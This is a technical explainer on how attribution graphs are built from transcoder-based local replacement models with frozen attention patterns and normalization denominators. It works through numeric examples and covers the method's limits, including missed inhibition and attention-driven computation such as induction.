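1. Attention adds the same vectors in both models, because the inputs and the OV matrices are the same, and the saved patterns and denominators are the ones the underlying model used. So x^ℓ is the same.
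2. The encoder at layer ℓ reads the same vector that it read when the software computed the errors, so it produces the same features.
3. The reconstruction depends only on the features at layer ℓ and earlier layers, and all of these match. So it is again ŷ^ℓ.
4. Adding the error gives ŷ^ℓ + (y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ) = y^ℓ, the true MLP output. The stream that leaves the layer is x^ℓ + y^ℓ in both models.

Both suppositions therefore also hold at the start of layer ℓ + 1. They hold at layer 1 because both models use the same embeddings and there are no earlier features. So they hold at every layer, and the final residual streams are equal. The last normalization uses its saved denominator and the unembedding matrix is the same, so the logits match.

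The supposition about earlier features is there because a CLT feature writes to later layers. With per-layer transcoders, equal residual streams are enough.

The proof does not depend on how good the CLT is. A CLT with random weights would have much larger errors, but adding them back would still restore the original activations exactly, so the match alone is no evidence that the features are the right ones.

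Freezing isn't necessary for the match either. Without it, the attention heads would compute the same weights from the same residual stream, and the denominators would also be the same. Freezing makes a difference only when something changes, such as when a researcher removes a feature.

### What "exact" covers

On this prompt, the local replacement model has the same residual stream as the original model at every layer and position, the same attention layer outputs and, with the error nodes added, the same MLP outputs. It also has the same logits at every position, so it gives every possible next token the same probability, which is a much stronger match than agreeing on the most likely token. The match doesn't cover quantities that the local replacement model never computes, such as neuron activations, queries and keys.

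The match is exact only up to rounding, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. *DifFRACT* describes this problem with attention. The underlying model computes attention with a fast combined routine, while the frozen version multiplies the saved pattern by the value vectors explicitly, and the results differ slightly. The method also saves that difference and adds it back as a constant, but small differences still build up from layer to layer of the image generator.

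*DifFRACT* also measured how much the rounding matters for FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates an image in four passes. Its local replacement model covers 16 blocks of the network and applies to one pass at a time. Over 512 prompts, the average cosine similarity between the final image representations and the originals (1 means the vectors point in the same direction) was 0.985 when the replacement model was used in the first pass and 1.0000 when it was used in the last. A rounding difference in the first pass has three more passes in which to grow. With transcoders in all four passes and no error terms, the similarity was only 0.784.

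The average of 0.985 falls short of the 1 that an exact match would give. The model used bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* uses no transcoders and treats a language model's attention, normalization and gated activations as constants on one input. In double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, the resulting linear system reproduces the model's output embedding with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The models and constructions differ, but the comparison suggests that the number format is the main limit on the match.

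Rounding could matter more for JumpReLU features, whose output jumps at the threshold, than for the plain ReLU features in *DifFRACT*. A tiny rounding difference could switch a feature on or off, but only if the software reruns the transcoder in a new forward pass.

A different prompt needs new constants. In the two-position example, suppose the first token changes so that both embeddings are 1. The true layer-1 MLP adds 0 to an input of 1, as it did at position 2, so position 1 should stay at 1. Feature f is now inactive, which is correct, but the old error still adds 0.2 and brings the residual stream to 1.2. The old attention weights are wrong as well. If the head's scores depend only on the residual stream, two identical positions get equal weights of 0.5 each. Position 2 should then receive 0.5 from attention, but the old constants give

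0.5 × (0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.56

Adding a token to the end of a prompt is less disruptive. Attention moves information only forwards, so the new token can't change the computation at earlier positions. The existing constants stay valid, and only the new position needs its own errors, denominators and attention weights. This helps when a model writes an answer of several tokens, since each token extends the prompt by one position.

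### How software does it without rebuilding the model

Researchers who only want the direct effects between features can skip the new forward pass. The *circuit-tracer* library gets the same numbers from an ordinary run of the underlying model by changing how it computes gradients. According to Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing*, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library as Anthropic Fellows, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list a separate implementation, called Attribute, from the research group EleutherAI.

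A gradient is the rate at which one number in a computation changes when an earlier number changes slightly. Software computes it with a backward pass, which starts at the later number and works back through the computation one operation at a time. Training uses the same procedure. PyTorch, the library that *circuit-tracer* builds on, has an operation called `.detach()`, also known as a stop-gradient, that makes the backward pass treat a number as a constant. The number keeps its value, so the forward pass is unaffected, but no gradient flows through it to the operations that produced it.

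Hanna and Ameisen detach the attention patterns, the normalization denominators and the feature activations. The errors are also constants, so the whole MLP output is constant, and Hanna and colleagues accordingly describe the method as stopping gradients at the MLP outputs. Gradients can then flow back only through the residual connections, the OV matrices and the linear part of normalization.

The software finds what directly affects a feature by running a backward pass from the point where the feature reads the residual stream, with the feature's encoder vector as the starting gradient. For a logit, the pass starts at the final residual stream, and the starting gradient is the token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector. Subtracting the average removes effects that raise all logits equally, which don't change the probabilities.

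The backward pass gives a gradient vector at every earlier layer and position. The direct effect of a source is the dot product of that gradient with the vector the source wrote there. This vector is the embedding for a token, the error vector for an error, and the activation times the decoder vector for a feature. A CLT feature writes to several layers, so the software adds up the dot products over those layers.

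In the two-position example, the software's gradient method gives the same effect of f on the logit as the local replacement model. We can compute this effect directly by removing what f writes while holding the output of g at 1.89. The residual stream at position 1 falls by 2.8, so attention reduces what reaches position 2 by 0.6 × 0.5 × 2.8 = 0.84, and the logit falls by 0.84. The software instead starts at the logit with a gradient of 1 and works backward. Because the layer-2 MLP output is detached, the gradient passes unchanged along the residual connection. It then passes back through attention to position 1, where it becomes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Multiplying this by the 2.8 that f wrote also gives 0.84.

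The two methods agree because every step between the source and the target is linear once the patterns and denominators are fixed and the other features are held constant. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so multiplying the slope by the full amount the source wrote gives the source's full contribution. The backward pass computes the correct slopes because it uses the patterns and denominators from the forward pass, which are the same constants the local replacement model uses.

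Ameisen and colleagues write the gradient as a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either stays at its position through the residual connection, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the attention weight and the head's OV matrix. Even with a one-token prompt and one head per layer, a 40-layer model has 2⁴⁰ paths from start to finish, or about a trillion, but the backward pass computes their sum without listing them.

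The result would change if the gradient could flow through any of the detached quantities. If the attention patterns were not detached, the gradient would include the effect of small changes in where the heads attend. If the original MLPs were not detached, it would pass through their neurons, which the transcoders are used to avoid. If the transcoder replaced the MLP but g were not detached, the gradient at position 1 would rise from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and the effect of f on the logit would rise from 0.84 to about 1.43. This larger number includes the effect that passes through g, which an attribution graph shows separately as an effect of f on g and an effect of g on the logit.

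The transcoders are still needed to find the features and errors, but after that a forward pass can run without their encoders and decoders. *DifFRACT* uses this shortcut in its "tracing mode", where each MLP returns its saved output as a constant. The software can then move the transcoder weights out of GPU memory until it needs them.

Each target needs its own backward pass, so the compute required rises with the number of features. *circuit-tracer*, by Hanna and colleagues, starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those already account for 95% of the probability. By default, it limits the graph to 7,500 features and processes 256 targets at a time, so a full graph takes about 30 batches. In the image model, which has 1,536 positions, *DifFRACT* stops after 1,000 backward passes. A graph typically takes about 40 minutes on one Nvidia H100, including accuracy tests.

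Software can also change a feature without assembling the local replacement model. For this, Hanna and Ameisen compute

Δ = W_dec(z′ − z)

where z holds the original feature activations and z′ the altered ones, and add Δ to the true MLP output. This gives the same MLP output as decoding the altered features and adding the saved error. Switching off f in the example gives Δ = 1.4 × (0 − 2) = −2.8, which reduces the MLP output from 3 to 0.2, exactly the error.

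From the next layer onwards, this experiment runs on the underlying model, with its own MLPs and, unless the researcher freezes them, its own attention patterns. To test how the local replacement model responds to a change, the software has to run the assembled forward pass, applying the encoders and thresholds and holding the errors constant. Ameisen and colleagues do this when they make the same change to both models and compare the results.

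## What do the frozen parts make linear, and what stays nonlinear?

Once the attention patterns and normalization denominators are held constant, each feature's preactivation is a linear function of the activations of earlier features, the token embeddings and the error terms. It is therefore a sum with one term per source, and each term is that source's direct effect on the feature. In an attribution graph, the nodes are the embeddings, active features, errors and output logits, and each edge's weight is the direct effect of one node on another.

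The split is exact because every step between a source and the feature it feeds into is linear: the residual connections, the OV matrices with their saved attention weights, the divisions by saved denominators, and the dot product with the encoder vector. If the model or transcoder has biases, they add a fixed amount that doesn't come from any source.

### The formula for one effect

Take a source feature s at layer ℓ_s and a target feature t at a later layer ℓ_t. Ameisen and colleagues define the effect of s on t as

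A_(s→t) = a_s w_(s→t)

w_(s→t) = Σ_{ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t} W_enc,t · M_ℓ W_dec,s^ℓ

Here a_s is the source's activation, W_dec,s^ℓ is the vector the source writes to layer ℓ, and W_enc,t is the direction the target reads. M_ℓ is the frozen linear map from the MLP output of layer ℓ, at the source's position, to the point where the target reads. With a per-layer transcoder, only the first term of the sum remains.

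For an embedding or an error that writes a vector v, the effect is W_enc,t · M v. The preactivation of t is then the sum over all sources:

h_t = Σ_s A_(s→t)

(Ameisen and colleagues print this sum with w in place of A, apparently by mistake, since the weights add up to the preactivation only after each one has been multiplied by its source's activation.)

The map M_ℓ adds up all the paths from source to target through residual connections and attention heads. Suppose that s is at layer 1 and t is at layer 3, both at the same position, in a model with one head per layer. If B₂ and B₃ stand for what the heads at layers 2 and 3 do to a vector at that position, then

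M₁ = I + B₂ + B₃ + B₃B₂

The identity matrix I represents the path that uses only residual connections. The next two terms each represent a path through one head, and the last represents the path through both. If s and t are at different positions, every path between them includes at least one head, because only attention moves information between positions. The edge's weight is the sum of the effects along all paths, so two paths with effects of 5 and −4 appear as an edge of weight 1.

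Along the residual-only path, the weight is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the vectors that the source writes between the two layers. Ameisen and colleagues call this number a virtual weight, and it is the same on every prompt apart from the normalization denominator. The paths through heads depend on the attention patterns, so the source can affect the target differently on two prompts even if the source is equally active on both.

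These effects are linear only because transcoders also keep the original MLPs off the paths between features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, gave up this advantage to see which attention heads carry an effect. The number of head-to-head paths between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so they instead used autoencoder features on the residual stream of every layer. An effect between neighbouring layers then passes through at most one head, but it can also pass through the original MLP, where they have to use a slope that may hold only for the prompt being studied.

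### The sums in the two-position example

In the two-position example from the previous section, feature g reads the residual stream at position 2 and has a preactivation of 2.70, which is the sum of four contributions. The embedding at position 2 is 1. It reaches g through the residual connection and through the head's attention from position 2 to itself, so it contributes 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 1.20. Everything at position 1 reaches g only through the head, which multiplies it by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The embedding there is 2 and contributes 0.60, feature f's output of 2.8 contributes 0.84, and the error of 0.2 contributes 0.06.

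The effect of f matches the formula's product of activation, decoder weight, frozen map and encoder weight, 2 × 1.4 × 0.3 × 1. The same four sources have the same direct effects on the logit, because the unembedding also multiplies by 1. The rest of the logit comes from feature g and the layer-2 error.

| Source | Direct effect on g's preactivation | Direct effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding at position 2 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
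| Embedding at position 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Feature f | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Layer-1 error | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Feature g | none | 1.89 |
| Layer-2 error | none | 0.11 |
| Total | 2.70 | 4.70 |

The direct effect of f on the logit is not its whole effect, because f also raises g. If a researcher removes f from the local replacement model, the preactivation of g falls from 2.70 to 1.86. This is still above the threshold of 1, so the output of g falls by 0.7 × 0.84 = 0.588. The logit falls by

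0.84 + 0.588 = 0.84 × 1.7 = 1.428

and ends at 3.272. The factor of 1.7 applies to anything that arrives at position 2 before the layer-2 MLP: 1 for the residual connection and 0.7 for the route through g.

Tracing can also continue until only embeddings and errors are left. Feature f got its whole activation from the embedding at position 1, so its 1.428 is credited to that embedding, which already had 0.60 × 1.7 = 1.02. The embedding at position 2 contributes 1.20 × 1.7 = 2.04. Together the embeddings supply 4.488 of the logit, and the errors supply the remaining 0.212, the same gap that appeared when the errors were left out. Ge and colleagues prove the general result for their own graphs, that an output node's value equals the sum of what flows to it from all the nodes that have no inputs.

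Multi-step effects can matter more than direct ones in a real model. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the answer is "accountant". They changed the activations of features for the planned word, once letting the change spread through later features and once holding all other features fixed, which left only the direct effect. With the other features fixed, switching off the planned-word features did much less harm, and amplifying them hurt as often as it helped. Much of their influence therefore ran through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an".

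### The thresholds

The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. JumpReLU leaves preactivations above the threshold unchanged, so the incoming effects on an active feature add up to its activation. The local replacement model is linear as long as the same features stay active.

An attribution graph doesn't show how close a feature is to its threshold. If the threshold of g were 2 instead of 1, g would still be active at 2.70 on the original prompt, and every number in the table would be the same. But removing f would now lower g to 1.86 and switch it off. The logit would then drop by 2.73 instead of 1.428, because it would lose all 1.89 that g contributed as well as the 0.84 that comes directly from f. Ge and colleagues likewise point out that one active ReLU feature affects the next linearly, but that an effect over several steps may not be linear, because a feature along the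 way may switch off.

Without thresholds, though, the features could only compute sums. Ameisen and colleagues show what this means for addition. Suppose that a feature should be active whenever two numbers add up to 5, and that its preactivation is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Then

h(1+4) + h(2+3) = h(1+3) + h(2+4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active on 1+4 and 2+3, both preactivations on the left are above its threshold, so at least one on the right must be too. The feature is therefore also active on 1+3 or 2+4, where the sum is not 5. (The argument assumes that the attention patterns and denominators are the same for all four problems.)

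A correct "sum is 5" feature therefore needs an intermediate layer of features. Ameisen and colleagues found such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=". One is active when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9. A threshold can produce this behaviour. If each digit contributes 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the feature activates only when both digits are present. These intermediate features then feed others that represent a sum ending in 5. In the graph for one prompt, the contributions to each feature add up, so the graph doesn't show that the 6-and-9 feature requires both digits. Finding that out requires testing other prompts or removing one of the inputs.

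### Inactive features and missed inhibition

Inhibition appears in the graph as a negative effect if the target feature stays active. Ge and colleagues studied a feature in GPT-2 Small that is active inside square brackets. In text such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature contributed 314.2% of the in-bracket feature's activation at the "3". The figure exceeds 100% because other contributions are negative, mainly those from a closing-bracket feature at the end of the inner pair.

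If the inhibition is strong enough to switch the target feature off, both normally disappear from the graph, which by default includes only active features. An inactive feature writes nothing, so it has no later effects, but the reason it is inactive may be an important part of why the model gave its answer.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model outputs an apology because the name is unfamiliar. "Can't answer" features, which are active by default when a user asks something, promote the apology. When the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, the model outputs "Basketball", partly because features for known people suppress the "can't answer" features. A graph for the Jordan question can show how the features for Jordan and basketball raise the score of the answer. But it doesn't show why the model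 didn't output an apology, because the "can't answer" features are inactive.

A third feature in the two-position example shows how much the graph can omit. Let feature k read at layer 2 with an encoder weight of −1, an encoder bias of 3, a threshold of 0.5 and a decoder weight of −1. At position 2 its preactivation is 3 − 2.7 = 0.3, so it is inactive, the logit stays at 4.7 and the graph does not change. If f is removed, the preactivation of k rises to 3 − 1.86 = 1.14, so k becomes active and lowers the logit by a further 1.14. The total drop is 2.568, but the effects in the graph add up to only 1.428. Rerunning the local replacement model without f does produce the full drop, because the model still contains the encoder of k, which the graph leaves out.

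The preactivation of an inactive feature is still a linear sum. For k, it is the bias of 3 minus 1.20, 0.60, 0.84 and 0.06. A researcher who suspects that k matters can therefore add it to the graph and see what suppresses it. Choosing which feature to suspect is hard, since a large transcoder has tens of millions of inactive features on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing the Jordan and Batkin questions and looking at the features active on at least one of them. This works well when there is an obvious second prompt. They also suggest removing active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones then switch on, but leave this to future work.

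Virtual weights cover all pairs of features, but they don't solve the problem. Most of these weights are between features that never interact in practice, so a natural filter keeps only the pairs that are sometimes active together. But if one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, and the filter removes the inhibition a researcher would want to find. In a sample of 1,000 features from the 18L research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that all pairs and the pairs that were ever active together differed clearly in their large negative weights. A strong negative weight could itself keep two features from being active together.

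### What a frozen denominator changes

Freezing the denominator has consequences that are easy to calculate. RMS normalization, which many recent models use, divides the vector x by its root mean square:

y = x / σ, where σ = √(‖x‖² / d)

and d is the number of entries. (The formula leaves out the learned weights and a small constant ε that prevents division by zero.) Since σ depends on every entry of x, a small change in x alters the output in two ways, by changing the entry itself and by changing σ. The derivative has a term for each:

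True: (1/σ)(I − xxᵀ/(dσ²))

Frozen: I/σ

The true derivative gives zero for any change along x itself. Since dσ² equals ‖x‖²,

(1/σ)(x − x(xᵀx)/‖x‖²) = (1/σ)(x − x) = 0

The result is zero because lengthening x does not change the normalized output, but this is a serious problem for assigning credit. If x is the sum of several sources, a common way to compute each source's contribution is to multiply the source by the derivative. Since the sources add up to x, their contributions add up to zero with the true derivative, but to x/σ, the actual output, with the frozen one.

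In a small example, x = (3, 4) is the sum of two sources, (3, 0) and (0, 4), and a feature reads only the first entry of the normalized vector. Normalization divides x by σ = √12.5 ≈ 3.54, so the feature's input is 3/3.54 ≈ 0.849. The table compares the two kinds of contribution with the effect of removing a source and recomputing σ.

| | Source (3, 0) | Source (0, 4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution with σ frozen | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |
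| Contribution with the true derivative | 0.543 | −0.543 | 0 |
| Drop in the reading when the source is removed | 0.849 | −0.566 | 0.283 |

The frozen contributions add up to the reading, and the first source's contribution correctly predicts the effect of removing that source. But the frozen method assigns no effect to the second source, although removing it would raise the reading from 0.849 to 1.414, because a smaller σ gives the first entry more weight. The true derivative predicts the effect of removing the second source almost correctly, but its prediction for the first source is wrong.

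Frozen contributions therefore add up to the actual value, as the edges of an attribution graph must, but they can mispredict what would happen if a source were missing. The error appears in experiments that change the stream. Doubling x to (6, 8) also doubles the true σ, so the output stays at about (0.85, 1.13). With σ frozen at 3.54, the output doubles to (1.70, 2.26). Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is why the size of a perturbation drifts so far from its size in the underlying model.

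Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the same collapse for layer normalization with ε included. The contributions to the inputs add up to only a fraction of the contributions to the outputs:

1 − Var[x] / (ε + Var[x])

With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, the fraction is about one in 100,000. The loss also appeared in whole models. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the sum of the contributions computed with ordinary gradients was almost anticorrelated with the output they were meant to explain. When Ali and colleagues treated the denominators and attention weights as constants, the sums came close to the outputs, with small gaps probably due to biases.

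They also tested whether freezing ranks the input words better by importance. Starting from a sentence of blank tokens, they restored the words in order of their contributions and measured how quickly the classifier's probability for the correct label rose. On a set of film reviews, ordinary gradients scored 0.847. Freezing only the attention weights raised this to 0.855, freezing only the denominators raised it to 0.907, and freezing both raised it to 0.908. Freezing both also beat freezing neither on each of the other eight datasets. The test used small classifiers and measured only the order of the words, so it supports using freezing to find important sources but not to predict the size of an effect.

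Freezing a normalization denominator can give a very inaccurate estimate of the size of a component's effect. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much each attention head in GPT-2 Small directly changes the logit of the correct next token. They subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, let the last normalization recompute its denominator, and compared the result with the estimate from a frozen denominator. Over 1,000 sequences, the frozen estimate's average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. The error was zero in a version of the model with normalization removed.

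This figure covers whole heads and raw logits, while attribution graphs use features and subtract the average logit, so the error in a graph could be larger or smaller. But it need not shrink just because a feature writes less than a head does. For a small source s, the true effect is the frozen one minus

reading × (x · s) / ‖x‖²

and both the frozen effect and this correction shrink in proportion to s. The relative error depends on direction. It is close to zero if s is at right angles to the residual stream and large if s points along it.

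Some parts of a model affect its output mainly through the normalization denominator. GPT-2 Medium has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which write large vectors that change all logits by about the same amount. This keeps the ranking of tokens the same, but the large vectors raise the denominator, which brings the logits closer together and makes the model less certain. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the input of each of three such neurons with its average, the model's predictions got worse. The same change had no effect in the version without normalization. A transcoder feature that worked like this would have almost no effect on the logits in an attribution graph, because the denominator is constant there and subtracting the average logit removes the shift shared by all logits.

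A shared denominator can also link unrelated information earlier in a model. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) points out that two kinds of information stored in separate directions still interfere, because each changes the factor that scales the other. In models trained on addition, changing the vectors' lengths by up to 10% switched attention to a different token about 1% of the time. The interference was therefore usually harmless in those models, but a local replacement model leaves it out.

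An alternative to freezing is to study a model that has no normalization. Baroni and colleagues replaced the normalization denominators in GPT-2 with fixed averages, one at a time, and trained the model briefly after each step to recover. In the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, this raised the prediction loss by only about 0.03. Direct effects on the logits are then exact without freezing. But the resulting model differs from the original and is more overconfident. Removing normalization also didn't make gradient estimates through several layers more accurate, which suggests that the attention patterns and MLPs are the larger source of error in those estimates.

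### Where freezing came from

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues froze attention patterns to separate the question of what information a head moves, given its pattern, from the question of why it has that pattern. Ameisen and colleagues credit this work for the general approach, including a way to extend it to MLPs.

Ali and colleagues arrived at the same step in 2022 from relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass a network's output backwards through its layers as shares of credit. These methods aim for conservation, meaning that the inputs' shares should add up to the output. Ordinary gradients don't satisfy conservation in attention or normalization. In attention, this is because they count both the content that a head moves and the change in where it attends. Treating the attention weights and normalization denominators as constants restores conservation. The same idea had already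 worked for the gates of LSTMs, an older kind of language network. Implementing it takes only a few calls to `.detach()`, the PyTorch operation that *circuit-tracer* also uses.

By 2025, as Baroni and colleagues note, holding the denominator constant was the most common way to deal with normalization in this field, and the autoencoder study by Bricken and colleagues had used it in 2023. The MLPs remained the main obstacle until two groups combined frozen attention with transcoders in 2024. Dunefsky and colleagues took the attention weights as given and calculated how much each earlier token contributed to a feature through a particular head:

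attention weight × (W_OVᵀ W_enc,t) · x

Here x is the residual stream at the earlier token and W_OV is the head's combined OV matrix. Multiplying W_OV into the encoder vector gives the direction that the feature in effect reads at that token. The calculation was then repeated for the most important sources, and only the strongest connections were kept at each step.

Ge and colleagues described the result as a linear computation graph with a ReLU inside each node. They also trained autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers, so their graphs had features for both attention and MLPs. Reconstruction errors were nodes without inputs, as in a local replacement model, but Ge and colleagues deleted them before looking for circuits because nobody could interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues kept the errors in the graph and merged repeated features into cross-layer ones.

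## What is lost when attention patterns are frozen?

A local replacement model with frozen attention patterns can show what a head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended where it did. This loss is small on many prompts because most of the computation happens in the features, but it is larger on prompts where the model's main task is to find the right token to read from.

Suppose the attention head in the two-position example scores a position by multiplying a weight of 0.1014 by the residual stream at the query position and the residual stream at the position being scored. The query comes from position 2. The stream is 5 at position 1 and 1 at position 2, so position 1 scores 0.1014 × 1 × 5 = 0.507 and position 2 scores 0.101. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The table shows the effect of removing feature f, which wrote 2.8 of the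 5 at position 1.

| | With f | Without f, frozen pattern | Without f, live pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at position 1 | 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Attention weight on position 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Amount the head adds at position 2 | 1.70 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

With the attention pattern frozen, removing f lowers the value at position 2 by 0.84, which is the direct effect shown in the graph. If the pattern is recomputed, the drop is 0.88, because removing f also reduces the head's attention to position 1. The graph leaves out only about 5% of the effect here, but in other cases it can leave out nearly all of it.

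### Two prompts the graph fails to explain

Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which freezing attention made their graphs "essentially useless". They describe two in detail, both run on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features at the first mention to features that promote the word "Sally", and to the logit itself. It doesn't show why the attention heads read from that token rather than from "visiting" or "sad".

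Researchers had already explained this behaviour, called induction, in two-layer attention-only models. An early head copies information about each token to the next position, so the "Sally" position also records that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a later head, called an induction head, attends to positions whose previous token matches the current one. It therefore attends to "Sally" and copies it to the output. Both steps depend on where heads attend, and the graph built with frozen attention shows neither. Ameisen and colleagues concede that one could see their method as a regression here, since older methods had recovered the mechanism.

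The other prompt asks what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". In the graph, this answer comes mainly from a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", with a further direct path from the "B" token. The graph doesn't show how the model picked out 1945, which is the only hard part of the question.

Further work by hand found three features that are active on the correct option of a multiple-choice question, and interventions showed that they matter a great deal. Ameisen and colleagues therefore guessed that earlier heads copy "B" to the tokens of "1945", where a "correct answer" feature also becomes active, and that heads at the end of the prompt attend to wherever that feature is active and copy the letter from there. They also mention another possible explanation for the direct path from the "B" token, in which the model tags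 each letter and its answer with a shared vector and uses the tag to find the letter. The graph doesn't show which explanation is right. An experiment inside the local replacement model wouldn't show it either, because the attention patterns are frozen and the heads would keep reading from option B even if a researcher deleted every "correct answer" feature.

Ameisen and colleagues defend the method by noting that they chose case studies in which attention patterns were not central to the computation. This is a fair defence of those case studies, but it makes the published successes a poor guide to how often the method works on unselected prompts. A researcher starting on a new behaviour may not know in advance whether attention patterns are central to it.

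The problem appears to some extent even in the chosen prompts. For example, 18L completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the word "National" has very little influence in the graph. The suspected reason is that it acts mainly by changing where heads attend.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues, whose group overlaps with the original one, published a partial fix. Like Ge and colleagues, they expand the attention score, before the softmax, into a sum over pairs of parts, one from each position's residual stream. This works because the score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in either residual stream when the other is fixed.

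Write the residual stream at the query position as Σ_i a_i v_i + b + e_q, where a_i is the activation of feature i, v_i is its direction, b is the autoencoder's bias and e_q is what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The key position has its own features and its own error e_k. With W_QK as the product of the head's query and key matrices, the score is

score = (Σ_i a_i v_i + b + e_q)ᵀ W_QK (Σ_j a_j v_j + b + e_k)

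Multiplying out gives

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j)
 + Σ_i a_i v_iᵀ W_QK (b + e_k)
 + Σ_j a_j (b + e_q)ᵀ W_QK v_j
 + (b + e_q)ᵀ W_QK (b + e_k)

The first line has one term for each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature. The other lines pair features with biases and errors, and biases and errors with each other. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions and list them by size so that a researcher can see which pairs contributed most. Models usually also divide the score by a constant, the square root of the number of entries in the query vector.

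In the two-position example, the only source at the query position is an embedding of 1. The sources at position 1 are its embedding, feature f and the layer-1 error. The score of 0.507 is the sum of the contributions from pairing the query embedding with each of these sources: 0.203 for the embedding, 0.284 for f and 0.020 for the error. Feature f accounts for more than half of the score, which the graph with frozen attention cannot show.

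Each feature pair's term has a factor that depends on the prompt, a_i a_j, and one that does not, v_iᵀ W_QK v_j. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which derives a similar expansion without error terms, treats the fixed factor as a property of the head that can be studied without any prompt, much like the virtual weights between transcoder features. The number of feature pairs grows quadratically with the number of active features. If 100 features are active at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. Ameisen and colleagues anticipated this approach and listed the quadratic growth as its main drawback.

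The calculation needs two adjustments for real models. If the model normalizes the residual stream before computing queries and keys, the feature directions must first pass through a linearized version of the normalization. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position. The matrix between the two features then changes with position, so part of the attention score reflects positional information that is absent from the residual stream.

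### Finding the heads behind an edge

Explaining a head's attention pattern is useful only if that head mattered for the answer. An edge in an attribution graph sums the effects through every head and chain of heads, so it doesn't show which pattern needs explaining.

Splitting an edge's weight into contributions from each path is hard when the edge connects nodes many layers apart, because the number of paths multiplies with every layer in between and a backward pass gives only the sum of their contributions. Using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) doesn't help, since its features can also be many layers apart.

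The number of paths stays small if each one has to stop at a feature in every layer. Kamath and colleagues experimented with three ways of arranging this:

- Multi-token transcoders replace the attention layer with sparse features that can read from other positions. Each feature has its own combination of heads to carry it, so no chain of heads is involved.
- Autoencoders on the output of each attention layer turn whatever the heads wrote into features, which join the transcoder features in the graph.
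- Autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer decompose the whole stream, and the graph connects only features in neighbouring layers.

They chose the residual-stream autoencoders because the other two designs accumulated error from layer to layer, until error nodes dominated the attributions. Each residual-stream autoencoder takes the true activations at its layer as input, so errors from earlier layers do not carry over.

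This choice gives up exact linearity, one of the main advantages of the original construction, because effects now also pass through the underlying model's own MLPs. The encoders here only measure which features are active, whereas a transcoder's encoder is also part of a working replacement for the MLP. The repaired graph explains attention better, but it no longer describes a local replacement model.

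Each edge in the new graph has three parts: one through attention, one through the MLP and one through the residual connection. For a source feature s at position p_s and a target feature t at position p_t, the part through attention is

Σ_h a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_O^h W_V^h v_s) × A^h(p_t, p_s)

where A^h(p_t, p_s) is the weight that head h gives to the source's position. Each term of the sum is one head's loading on the edge. A loading is large only if the source is active, the OV circuit turns its direction into something close to the target's, and the head attends to the right place. Researchers take the heads with the largest loadings on an edge and then look up the QK attributions for those heads.

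### Aunt Sally and the multiple-choice question again

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the edges from the first "Sally" to the features that promote the word. Their QK attributions suggest two overlapping heuristics: the heads attend to names in general, and more specifically to names of aunts and uncles. To test this on Haiku itself, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the "Sally" token, but only in the attention score calculations of the 3% to 10% of heads with the highest loadings. Haiku then predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

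The edges from the first "Aunt" to the first "Sally" explain how the later token came to carry the aunt information. The attention heads that form these edges respond to "first name" features on the query side and to features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. This is looser than the textbook account of induction, in which a head matches identical tokens. A prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue" showed both kinds of match. Query-side "Mary" features paired with features for the token after "Mary", and aunt-or-uncle features paired with each other, while the cross terms contributed little. The analysis ignores position, which probably matters when a text contains several names with titles.

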